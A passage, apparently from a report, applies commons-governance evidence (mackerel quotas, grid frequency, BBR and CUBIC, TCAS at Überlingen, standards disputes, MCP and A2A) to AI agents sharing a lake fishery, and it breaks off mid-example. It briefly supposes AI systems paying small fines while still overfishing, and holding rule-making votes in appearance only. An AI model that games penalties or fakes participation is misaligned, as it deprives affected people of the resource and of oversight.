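With no agreement among all of them, the parties announced their own quotas. The table shows the results in thousands of tonnes.

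| Year | Advised maximum | Sum of declared quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572 | 885 | 877 |
| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) |

ICES calculates that these quotas led to catches averaging 39% above its advice since 2010. Yet from 2010 to 2024, the total catch never exceeded the declared total by more than about 4%. Better monitoring would not have solved the problem, because most of the overfishing was within quotas the parties had announced. Their claims added up to too much, like those of the two systems that each claimed 30 of the lake's 50 fish.

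The breeding stock fell from 13 million tonnes in 2014 to 3 million in 2025, according to the campaign group Seas At Risk, which blames climate change as well as overfishing. ICES estimated the stock at 2.74 million tonnes in 2025, below the limit of 3.07 million under which it may no longer produce enough young fish. ICES also noted that few young fish had been joining the stock. It advised a catch of at most 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% less than its advice for the year before. Even with no fishing, it estimated a 39% chance that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027.

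### Two answers from one table

Norway, the UK and the Faroe Islands made a partial deal on mackerel quotas in June 2024 (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024), and Iceland joined them in December 2025. The text of the wider deal, the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), sets a total catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, 72% more than the scientific advice.

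That number also came from ICES. Its table of options included a catch based on

fishing pressure = normal pressure × (current stock ÷ target stock)

Multiplying the normal fishing pressure of 0.191 by the ratio of the stock (2.74 million tonnes) to the target (4.12 million) gives 0.127, which corresponds to a catch of 299,010 tonnes. ICES estimated a 57% risk that the stock would be below the limit in 2027 with this catch, compared with 50% for the advised catch. The four governments and the EU therefore had the same facts but disagreed about how much risk to take for another 125,000 tonnes of fish.

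The four allotted themselves 79.45% of the total. Payments in kind helped them agree. The other three transferred quota to the UK, raising its share from 25.36% to 30.55%, and the deal also covered access to each other's waters. About 61,400 tonnes remained for the EU, Greenland and Russia. Russia alone set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, according to SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing*.

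The EU at first followed the advice and provisionally cut its quota by 70%. Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* reports that after talks in early March 2026 made no progress, the EU reduced the cut to 48%, in line with the four. This gave Ireland another 8,000 tonnes. Claude made much the same choice in the mixed orchard, where it stopped sparing apples that the other agents would eat.

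The outcome was better than this history might suggest. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (Havforskningsinstituttet, Norway's marine research institute, 2026) estimates the 2026 catch at about 400,000 tonnes, more than twice the advised amount but about half the 2025 catch. A fair number of young fish helped the stock reach 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit. ICES advised a catch of up to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, which still leaves a 33% risk that the stock will fall below the limit in 2028. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) compared this figure with the previous advice, while *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) called it an 11% cut, presumably from the actual catch. An AI system given only the percentage could easily mistake whether the advised catch had risen or fallen.

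Judged by Ostrom's principles, the fishery has good monitoring but weak ways of making and enforcing shared rules. The four-party text names no arbiter. A party that overfishes by up to 10% loses the same amount from its next quota. This penalty is mild and sensible, but it applies only to the four parties.

Russia faces much harsher treatment. In June 2026, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, to which Russia belongs, limited Russia's catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* describes bans on refuelling Russian ships above that limit or letting them into port. Russia objected. Its quota was far larger than its neighbours thought fair, but the four had also exceeded the scientific advice without being barred from any port.

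Varughese and Ostrom's condition for overcoming differences is also missing here. Iceland went from almost no catch to a recognised share of 12.5% after years of fishing under quotas it set itself. A government that expects to gain by holding out has little reason to agree on better rules early.

### Six minutes lost on the power grid

A 2018 dispute between Serbia and Kosovo shows how a commons can keep working for a while despite a conflict over norms. Most of continental Europe shares one electricity grid, whose frequency should average 50 cycles per second. If one area uses more power than it supplies or imports by agreement, the frequency falls slightly across the whole grid.

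Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, but Serbia does not recognise it. In 2018, Serbia was still responsible for balancing the control area that included Kosovo's network. The two disagreed about who should cover the electricity used in Kosovo's mainly Serb north. Kosovo ran short, and Serbia did not make up the difference. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calculated a shortfall of 113 gigawatt-hours between mid-January and early March.

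The average frequency fell to 49.996 cycles per second. Many oven and radio clocks count these cycles to keep time, so they ran slow by 0.004 ÷ 50, or 0.008%. Over 50 days, that adds up to almost six minutes.

In March, Kosovo's government agreed to pay temporarily for the missing supply, and the grid operators then ran the frequency slightly high until the clocks caught up. Resolving the underlying question took until December 2020, when Kosovo's operator began to run its own control area in a block with Albania's.

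The operators could measure the shortfall and trace it to its source, which most fishery managers cannot do, but they had no authority to decide who owed the power, so they asked the governments to settle that. Meanwhile, the rest of the grid had enough reserve to keep the lights on and the lost energy could be replaced, whereas a fishery below its safe limit has neither advantage.

### Principles that suit AI systems

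Monitoring should be easier with AI systems than with fishers, because a system can log every order it gives to its boats. If the log also records the rule behind each order, the neighbour can tell whether an order broke a rule or followed a different norm. The log is the system's own account, so the regions would also need independent landing records. The evidence on accountability suggests using a monitor that both regions pay and can dismiss.

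Graduated sanctions would reduce the damage from a misread motive. After the hard winter in the earlier example, A retaliated at once for B's catch of 25, and the stock collapsed. If A had stayed at 15, the two fleets would have taken 40 a season and the stock would have held at 80, so A had time to start with a warning and ask which rule B was following. Later penalties must exceed the value of the extra fish, though, because a system told to maximise profit may just pay a small fine and keep taking them.

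The AI systems lack authority to bind their regions. This is more likely to stop them from resolving disputes than the effort of negotiating, since they can exchange arguments in seconds. The ministries could name an arbiter in advance and decide what happens while a case is open. When mackerel talks fail, each state sets its own quota, which makes failure attractive to a state that can fish heavily. If the ministries instead limited each fleet to 20 fish during a dispute at the lake, a full lake would stay full and neither side could gain by stalling.

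Nested authority has the weakest support in Cox and colleagues' figures, but it fits the problem of mandates well. The systems could adjust daily catches, the ministries could set seasonal quotas, and a treaty could set the principle for dividing the quotas. Two systems could then settle a dispute over one week's catch, but could not trade away a fifth of a region's quota to do it.

### Identity, reputation and dependence

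Other parts of Ostrom's list assume a lasting identity, which an AI system may not have. A record of past breaches is useful only if the offender remains the same. Norway can't become a different country to escape its record, but a ministry can replace its system overnight or run new copies under new names. Penalties should therefore apply to the region, whatever system it uses. This preserves the incentive to comply, but one model's good record is little evidence of how its successor will behave. The rules could require a region to announce updates and accept closer checks for a season after each one. Reputation was also the weakest of the mechanisms that Tewolde and colleagues tested on language models, even though their agents had accurate records to consult.

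Fishers also depend on the lake. Cox and colleagues describe research suggesting that commons are less robust when their users have other ways to make a living. An AI system doesn't make a living from the fish, and a ministry that judges it by this year's catch gives it no incentive to preserve fish for next year. Gupta and colleagues created this dependence in their simulation, which also had punishment and voting, by letting villagers starve. A real system's goals would need to include maintaining the long-term fish stock.

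Ostrom's participation principle is that the people who must live with the rules should help make them. It is the easiest principle to follow in appearance only, because two systems could propose and vote on rules every evening without involving those people. Some critics in Cox and colleagues' review worried that officials or powerful locals could undermine participation in practice even where it formally existed. At the lake, the people affected are the fishers, who have no vote in an agreement between the two systems unless their governments give them one.

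## Automated systems from different makers that already share a resource

Machines from different makers have shared resources for decades. Computers divide the capacity of Internet links, radios share the airwaves, airliners share airspace, and satellites maneuver to avoid each other in orbit. Most of these systems are far simpler than an AI agent, but each follows a rule about how much to take or when to give way, and the rules aren't always compatible.

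### One download against sixteen

An Internet link can carry only so much data per second. Packets that have to wait go into a buffer, and when the buffer is full, the router drops any more that arrive. Each sender sets its own speed using a congestion control algorithm, which responds to what happens to that sender's packets.

CUBIC, a widely used algorithm, treats a lost packet as a sign of crowding. It speeds up until it loses packets, slows down, and then speeds up again. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016 and uses for YouTube, instead sends at the fastest delivery rate it has recently measured. Once every eight round trips, it sends 25% faster to test whether more data will get through, and then 25% slower to clear any queue it caused. About every ten seconds, it almost stops sending to measure how long a round trip takes when the buffer is empty.

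When BBR and CUBIC share a link, BBR's faster bursts overfill the buffer and both lose packets. CUBIC then slows down, as its rule requires. The original version of BBR ignores the losses and uses the capacity that CUBIC gave up.

In tests, a single BBR flow (one stream of data, such as a download) took about 40% of a link even against 16 CUBIC flows. Each of those had less than 4%, although an equal split would have given all 17 flows about 6%. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues worked out the reason in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (2019). BBR never has more data in transit than

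2 × estimated rate × estimated round-trip time

Suppose the link forwards *c* packets per second, the full buffer holds *q* packets, and a fraction *p* of them belong to the CUBIC flows. BBR has the rest of the buffer and of the link, so its rate is (1 − *p*)*c*. When BBR pauses to measure the round trip, CUBIC's packets are still in the buffer and take *pq*/*c* seconds to clear. In a deep buffer, this wait is so long that we can ignore the rest of the trip, and BBR's limit becomes

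2 × (1 − *p*)*c* × *pq*/*c* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

BBR takes bandwidth from CUBIC until its own (1 − *p*)*q* packets reach this limit. That happens when *p* is one half, so BBR gets half the link regardless of the number of CUBIC flows. BBR's actual share is somewhat lower because it sends almost nothing during its pauses, and a deep buffer can take over a second to drain. With these pauses included, the formula gives about 44% for the test with 16 CUBIC flows.

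Ware and colleagues checked this explanation by doubling the limit in BBR's code. BBR's share rose to about 75%, as the formula predicts for the doubled limit.

BBR's designers added the limit only as a safeguard against delayed acknowledgements. Nobody had decided that one BBR flow should get as much bandwidth as ten CUBIC flows. The error in the round-trip measurement is also a kind of misprediction. If every sender paused at the same time, as BBR flows tend to do, the buffer would usually empty and the measurement would be right, but CUBIC senders don't pause.

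In Google's early tests, BBR appeared to leave CUBIC a generous share of the bandwidth. Ware and colleagues got the same results when they ran the two together for four minutes. But in a deep buffer BBR can take minutes to reach its final share, so a short compatibility test can be misleading.

### Newer versions and a repair in the router

Google released a second version of BBR in 2019, which slows down when it loses packets, and a third in 2023, which is less cautious than the second. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues tested all three versions in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025). The table shows how BBR did against a single CUBIC flow.

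| Version | Shallow buffer | Deep buffer |
|---|---|---|
| BBRv1 | More than its fair share | Less than its fair share |
| BBRv2 | Less | Less |
| BBRv3 | About its fair share | Less |

BBRv1's result in deep buffers fits the earlier finding, because 40% is less than a fair share against one CUBIC flow but far more than a fair share against 16.

The third version, BBRv3, seems to be a reasonable compromise on some networks but works less well on others. Sarpkaya and colleagues used round trips of 30 to 40 milliseconds. Another team used 100 milliseconds and found that BBRv3 dominated CUBIC in a shallow buffer, probably because CUBIC recovers more slowly from a loss on a longer path. BBRv1 also dominates BBRv3 in shallow buffers, so a company that upgrades can lose capacity to one that doesn't. One of BBR's main purposes is to keep queues short, but it did so only when no CUBIC flow or similar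 sender shared the buffer.

Wi-Fi makes sharing harder because it loses many packets for reasons other than crowding. In *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025), BBRv1 often exceeded 7.5 megabits per second while CUBIC ran below 5. BBRv2 slowed down in response to losses that crowding had not caused, and sometimes fell below 2. BBRv3 and CUBIC alternated, with one near 7.5 while the other dropped to 2 or 3.

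In *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025) made sharing fairer by changing how the Wi-Fi router manages its queue, without changing either algorithm. The method that helped most, FQ-CoDel, puts flows in separate queues and serves the queues in turn, so a sender that floods the router mostly delays itself. The senders don't have to agree to this division or even know about it. But giving every flow an equal turn is also a rule of fairness, and it favours a program that opens ten connections over a program that opens one.

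### Rival radios with a common language

Radio regulators usually prevent interference by giving each user a fixed band, which goes unused whenever that user isn't transmitting. From 2016 to 2019, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a competition to test whether radios could divide the airwaves themselves. Rival teams built the radios and the software that chose their frequencies, and several teams' networks had to work in the same band at once.

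*Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction* (2020), by one of the competing teams, describes a five-team match. Each network had to deliver its own data above a minimum rate and within a maximum delay. The networks also used a separate link to tell each other their locations, transmitting power and frequencies in a common language, the CIRN Interaction Language. The team's own radios measured the airwaves ten times a second, which would have let the team partly check what the others reported.

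The common language let the radios exchange facts, but DARPA's scoring made them leave room for each other. A team had to keep its rivals above set performance thresholds as well as do well itself, so it couldn't win by taking the whole band. Above those thresholds, a team had little reason to help a rival, because prize points in the final depended on rank.

Before the final, each team's radios played 105 matches in groups of three to five, according to Space Daily's *DARPA awards 6 teams during final Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Qualifier*. DARPA's programme manager said this was the first time the radios had outperformed conventional spectrum management. Ten teams competed in the final in October 2019, which had five elimination rounds with obstacles such as shrinking bandwidth and sudden surges in traffic, and a last round that added older radios sensitive to interference (DARPA,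 2019). GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won $2 million with a system based on reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error.

DARPA concluded that collaborating radios can beat fixed allocation. Hill reports in *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* that they did as well as or better than LTE, a mobile phone standard. This is encouraging, though DARPA was judging its own competition in scenarios it had designed. The result is weaker evidence about which design is best, because the winning team, GatorWings, narrowly escaped elimination twice and won by a single point.

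A ministry could judge its system at the lake similarly, counting its catch as a success only if the other fleet landed at least 20 fish and the stock held steady. But the teams accepted DARPA's thresholds to compete for its prizes, while the two regions would have to agree on thresholds themselves.

### Two orders in one cockpit

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes carried a working collision-avoidance system called TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened almost second by second.

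TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If two equipped planes get too close, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then have to carry out the advisories. That night, both planes were flying at about 36,000 feet. The Boeing was perhaps 50 feet lower, which was enough for TCAS to assign it the descent.

| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
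|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | | Controller starts to order a descent |
| 36 | TCAS advisory to descend | TCAS advisory to climb |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the order |
| 22 | TCAS advisory to descend faster | |
| 13 | Crew reports its descent by radio | |
| 8 | | TCAS advisory to climb faster |

The Tupolev was starting its descent when the TCAS advisory to climb sounded. "It says 'climb'," the copilot said, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory to descend, so both planes descended at nearly the same rate. TCAS could reverse its advisories only if the planes had swapped positions and were more than 100 feet apart, but they stayed too close together.

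The two TCAS units came from the same manufacturer and worked together as designed, but the crews differed over whether TCAS or the controller had priority. Either rule would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. TCAS had directed one plane to climb and the other to descend. If both crews had instead relied on the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at its assigned altitude and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

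The written rules did not settle this clearly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) let pilots use "their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A separate, mostly technical ICAO document warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots they must follow its advisories. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller's instructions top priority in one passage and prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS in another. The Boeing's operator told its crews never to manoeuvre against an advisory.

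A European leaflet had covered this situation and advised pilots to follow TCAS, but it was not legally binding for either plane. Russia's own right-of-way rule required that, when two planes approached each other at the same altitude, the pilot who saw the other plane on the left descend and the one who saw it on the right climb. This was the opposite of what TCAS advised these two planes. The BFU concluded that right-of-way rules made no practical difference here because neither crew could judge the other plane's path well enough by sight at night.

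Communication failures also contributed to the collision. TCAS could not automatically send its advisories to the controller, who was working alone at two stations and missed the Boeing crew's radio report. He therefore didn't know that he had ordered the Tupolev into the Boeing's path. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him but couldn't get through.

### Compliance after the rule changed

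Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller said. ICAO's revised rule requires them to do so immediately unless it would endanger the plane, and forbids them from manoeuvring in the opposite direction. It also gives warnings about stalling, dangerous winds and the ground priority over TCAS, so crews have a complete order of priority. The European air traffic agency told pilots of the reinforced rule in October 2003 (EUROCONTROL, 2003), and UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* makes the same priority binding.

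Pilots still often respond incorrectly to TCAS advisories. In Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?*, a study of radar data covering nine million flight hours, crews followed only 38% of advisories. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that 34% of responses went in the opposite direction to the advisory.

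Some of this noncompliance is poor execution rather than disobedience. FlightGlobal reports that about half of the pilots told to climb or descend did not do so fast enough, though the study could not establish directly whether the errors had made flying less safe. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) also found planes that flew every day with TCAS out of service or set to warn of nearby traffic without advising pilots how to avoid it.

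The aviation journalist Learmount describes a near miss much like Überlingen. A Boeing 767 crew ignored an advisory to descend and followed a controller's instruction to climb, while an Airbus crew obeyed an advisory to climb. The planes passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally. They had been under different control units, one for the upper airspace and one for the lower, and the Airbus had been cleared to climb because of a coordination error.

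### Satellites that both move

Two satellites on course to collide have a similar problem. They may hit each other if neither moves, but also if both move, because each will have planned its new path around the other's old one. Debris from a collision can stay in orbit for years, whereas a crowded Internet link recovers in seconds.

SpaceX's Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year, or roughly one every eleven days for each of its about 11,000 satellites, according to Pultarova's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026). A satellite can reliably avoid another only if its operator knows where the other is going. In six months, Starlink satellites had about 164,000 close approaches, or about 900 a day, within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to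 share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). These are SpaceX's own figures, and most of the approaches were presumably far from being collisions.

SpaceX publishes its planned paths every hour and offers other operators a free platform for spotting possible collisions. But only about half of the operators whose manoeuvring satellites it encountered in 2026 shared their flight paths. Sayers (2026) notes in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that the company's solution depends on its rivals' cooperation.

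Even with perfect information about flight paths, satellite operators still have to decide who should move. In 2019, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite after a paging system fault kept SpaceX's staff from seeing the latest warnings. Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, the Starlink satellite moves and NASA's stays on course, unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise. The two therefore don't have to agree on whose mission matters more each time their satellites approach each other.

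### When a priority rule is enough

A priority rule determines who gives way or which instruction prevails. The agreement between NASA and SpaceX suggests that such a rule can work between parties with different goals. At Überlingen, both crews and the controller wanted to avoid a collision, but that shared goal was not enough without a priority rule.

A pilot who descends to avoid another plane loses almost nothing, because the plane soon returns to its original altitude, and over many flights each airline will give way about as often as the others. Moving a satellite uses fuel and may interrupt its work, so operators have more reason to argue about who should move. When the congestion-control algorithm CUBIC shares a network link with the original BBR, it gives up capacity and doesn't get it back. If a priority rule always makes the same side give way, it also determines how much of the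 resource each side gets, and the losing side has good reason to reject it.

The two cases that were mainly about dividing a quantity needed an outsider who chose the division and could enforce it. FQ-CoDel gives each flow its turn, and DARPA's scoring set a minimum for each team. An ordinary priority rule does not require such an outsider, but the parties must still be able to tell whose turn it is and do what the rule requires. Satellite operators who keep their flight paths secret make it difficult to tell whose turn it is, and the Eurocontrol figures show that pilots often fail to do what the rule requires, even when their own lives are at stake.

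At the lake, a priority rule could settle which of two boats gives way when both head for the same bay, but it could not divide the season's 50 fish. If region A had the right to fish first without a limit, it could take all 50 and leave none for region B.

The treaty should also specify whose order prevails when orders conflict, and both systems' instructions should match the treaty. Suppose a joint monitor closes the lake because the stock is low, but one ministry tells its system to keep fishing. If that system obeys its ministry and the other obeys the monitor, the fleet that stops gives up its catch and the stock may collapse anyway. The ministries should test both systems with conflicting orders before relying on them. The Tupolev's pilots had passed their TCAS courses, but they had never practised in a simulator and, according to their airline, had never dealt with a TCAS incident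 in flight.

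## How international technical standards are agreed, and what agent protocols leave out

Pilots around the world follow the same order of priority because an international body wrote one down. AI systems from different makers could get common rules the same way, through a technical standard, which is a published specification that separately built products can follow. American and Chinese companies already use standards for exchanges between AI agents. These standards cover how agents find each other, prove who they are and hand over work, but not how they should divide a scarce resource. The history of standards suggests that rules for dividing resources would be much harder to agree on.

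### Committees and markets

A dispute over a standard has the same structure as the concert game. Two companies both sell more if their products work together, but each would prefer the other to adopt its design, because the company that gives in has to change its products. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared two ways of settling such a dispute. In a committee, the companies talk before either makes a choice it can't undo. In a market, one company commits to a design without talking and hopes the other will follow.

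A simplified version with two rounds shows the difference. As in the symmetric concert game, the company whose design wins gets 3, the other gets 2, and both get nothing if their products stay incompatible. In the committee, each company either insists or gives way. They agree if exactly one gives way, and otherwise they try once more. In the market, each company either launches its own design or waits. If only one launches, the other follows. If both wait, they get a second round, but if both launch, they are stuck with incompatible products.

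Suppose both companies choose at random with the same odds, set so that neither could do better by changing its own. In the last round, each then holds out for its own design 60% of the time. Holding out earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average, and giving way earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Working back to the first round gives these results:

| | Committee | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Each company holds out in round one | 69% | 47% |
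| They agree in round one | 43% | 50% |
| They agree by the end | 70% | 63% |
| Average payoff, ignoring delay | 1.75 | 1.58 |

Companies are more stubborn in the committee because a clash in the first round only delays them. Farrell and Saloner also found in their own model that the committee is slower but more likely to produce agreement, and that it performs better even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which the companies negotiate but either may go ahead alone, did better still.

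Going ahead alone works less well in a fishery than in setting a technical standard. A company can't easily change a design it has built into millions of products, so its rivals believe it will stick with that design. A government can change its fishing quota every year, so its neighbours may keep their own quotas and wait for it to back down, as the states that fish for mackerel did.

### Power and delay

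*Global Communications and National Power* (Krasner, 1991) argued that states' relative power explained the outcomes of their disagreements over broadcasting, the allocation of radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. The states mainly disagreed over which Pareto-optimal outcome to choose, so a lack of information or trust, a common explanation for failed cooperation, fits these cases poorly. A powerful state can influence who takes part in the talks and who moves first, and it can make refusal worse for the others.

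If Krasner is right, better data about the lake would not bring the two regions closer to a fair division. But his explanation is hard to refute, because one can nearly always find, after the event, some form of power that the winner had more of.

Conflict over who benefits from a standard also causes delay. Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, slowed between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, linked the slowdown to conflicts that arose as the Internet became a business. He compared standards with other IETF documents that nobody had to build products around. Greater commercial involvement was associated with longer delays only for the standards, so busier committees or harder technology can't be the whole explanation.

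Delay can help a standards body choose the better design. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe consensus as a war of attrition, in which the side that can hold out longer wins. A company that knows its design is good has more reason to hold out, so the better design tends to win. But the delay can outweigh this benefit. If one design is worth 110 to the industry, the other is worth 100, and each month of delay reduces that value by 2, a coin flip made at once gives 105 on average. A contest that always picks the better design beats the coin flip only if it ends within two and a half months. Farrell and Simcoe find that either a contest or a random choice can come out ahead, and that it can help to let a neutral party break the deadlock, even one that doesn't know which design is better.

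The regions at the lake have less reason to put up with delay. If they argued at length over whether to divide the fish by need or by past use, they would learn which region can withstand the delay, but not which rule is better.

### How the standards bodies vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through technical committees, in which each country has one vote. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states.

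| Body | Who decides | How a text passes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | One standards organisation per country | At least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve, and at most a quarter of all votes are against |
| ITU, radio treaty | States | A conference of states agrees, in practice by consensus |
| ITU, recommendations that affect policy or regulation | States | No state at the meeting objects |
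| IETF | Anyone who takes part | "Rough consensus", without formal membership |

Standards Law's *Part III* calls the IETF the extreme case of open membership. At the ITU, a single state can block some recommendations, whereas members of ISO and IEC can outvote even a large country. One reason countries accept this is that most industrial standards are voluntary, as Yates and Murphy point out. A country that loses the vote can usually keep using its own design at home. Only the ITU's radio treaty binds the states that join it.

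### China's alternative to Wi-Fi security

In the 2000s, China and the United States disagreed over which standard should replace the weak encryption of early Wi-Fi. The IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, developed a security method called 802.11i. China developed an incompatible method, the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI).

China first tried to settle the matter by announcing in 2003 that all wireless networks sold in the country would have to use WAPI, according to Tech Monitor. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of 11 Chinese companies (Ellinger, 2006). The American government objected, and China shelved the requirement.

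The dispute then moved to a joint committee of ISO and IEC. After more than a year of meetings in Orlando, Geneva, Beijing and elsewhere, the members voted on both methods in March 2006. 802.11i won 86% of the vote, according to Fierce Network's *802.11i gets favorable vote from ISO*. WAPI needed the support of 17 of the 25 members but got only eight, according to China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected*.

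These figures also suggest that some of WAPI's supporters did not oppose 802.11i. Eight votes against 802.11i would have been more than a quarter of the total, enough to block it. If roughly the same countries voted on both methods, only about four voted against 802.11i, so at least half of WAPI's supporters must have either approved it too or abstained. According to InformationWeek, many members said they wanted to harmonise the two methods, but with 802.11i as the basis.

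China's standards group asked ISO to annul the result. It accused the IEEE of conspiring against WAPI, insulting China and using threats, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (2006). The group said it had 49 pieces of evidence, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. A Chinese telecommunications expert quoted in Softpedia's *China Accuses IEEE of Conspiracy Against WAPI* blamed Intel's dominance of the market, since a vote for WAPI could have hurt companies that owned the existing technology.

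That explanation is close to Krasner's and is probably partly right, because 802.11i already had a strong position in the market. But some members who voted against WAPI also had good technical reasons. China had developed it in a fairly closed process and had not disclosed some of its security algorithms, so outside engineers couldn't check whether those algorithms were secure.

In June 2006, the Chinese delegation walked out of an ISO meeting held in the Czech Republic to hear the appeal, as Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006) reports. China had already said it would keep using WAPI at home, according to Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006). Two years later, China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) asked the same committee to accept WAPI as a separate standard instead of merging it with the IEEE's.

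China could keep its method with little inconvenience to anyone else, because a laptop can support two security methods and use whichever one the local network requires. The two regions can't do the same, because they can't split one season's fish both 25–25 and 30–20. A region that lost a vote on quotas would have to either fish by its neighbour's rule or break the standard.

### What agent standards cover

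Two protocols now dominate exchanges between AI agents and the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a database of catch records. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request carries the protocol version, the sender's identity and a list of what the sender can handle. An agent can query a server to find out what it offers, and must check which login service issued a permission code before using the code. According to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026), an organisation can now control centrally which servers its agents may use.

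The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, connects agents to each other. As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains, it standardises four things:

- An agent card is a public file that lists an agent's skills, its address and how to log in.
- A message carries text, files or data.
- A task is a piece of work that one agent asks another to do. It has a status, such as working, completed or rejected.
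- An artifact is the result of a task.

Both protocols belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The AAIF had 247 member organisations by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Alibaba was among the new members, and Huawei and Lenovo had joined in February. The AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to other companies' apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way.

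A2A reached this position through the mix of methods that Farrell and Saloner favoured. Google published the protocol on its own and gave it to a shared body two months later. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A two months after that. The companies had little to fight over, because a message format gives nobody a larger share of anything and few products depended on either protocol yet.

Governments and international bodies have mostly worked on other parts of the problem. In February 2026, the American standards institute NIST launched an initiative on AI agents. It supports industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, is best known for standards on terminology, risk and how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The Agent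 Network Protocol, an open-source project that began in China, lets agents prove their identity without a central registry and negotiate which message format to use. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 calls for AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights, but it leaves the content of those standards to the standards bodies.

### What the specifications leave out

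To manage a lake, AI systems would need ways to divide a scarce resource, declare norms, prove commitments and settle disputes. MCP and A2A provide none of these, though each has a feature that comes close.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* touches on scarcity when it mentions rate limits. A server that receives too many requests can refuse some and tell the sender when to try again. This works because the server has an owner who decides how much each user may have, but nobody owns the lake in that sense.

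The nearest thing to a way of declaring a norm is a set of labels in MCP. A tool's provider can use them to state whether the tool only reads data, can destroy anything, is safe to use twice, or reaches outside systems. None of these labels could express a rule such as "we take 25 fish whatever the stock". An A2A agent can describe its skills in ordinary words on its card, but Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists every field of the card, and none is for the rules an agent follows.

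Digital signatures come closest to proving a commitment. A signed card shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent will do what the card describes. A related payment protocol can show that a user authorised a purchase, which is a commitment only to pay.

A2A defines errors for technical problems, such as a task that doesn't exist or a version that the other side doesn't support. It has no error for a broken promise and no role for an arbiter to settle disputes. Kang and Diponegoro also found that agent protocols have no built-in way to vote or record dissent.

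A2A's designers built it to hand work from one agent to another, and a company that orders a sales report doesn't need an arbiter. The Internet's basic protocols don't specify fair prices either. The gap matters only if buyers take "interoperable" to mean that two systems can manage something together.

### Two systems at the lake

Suppose the hard winter has cut the stock to 80 fish and both regions' systems use A2A. An exchange before the season might go like this:

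1. System A reads system B's card, checks the signature and logs in.
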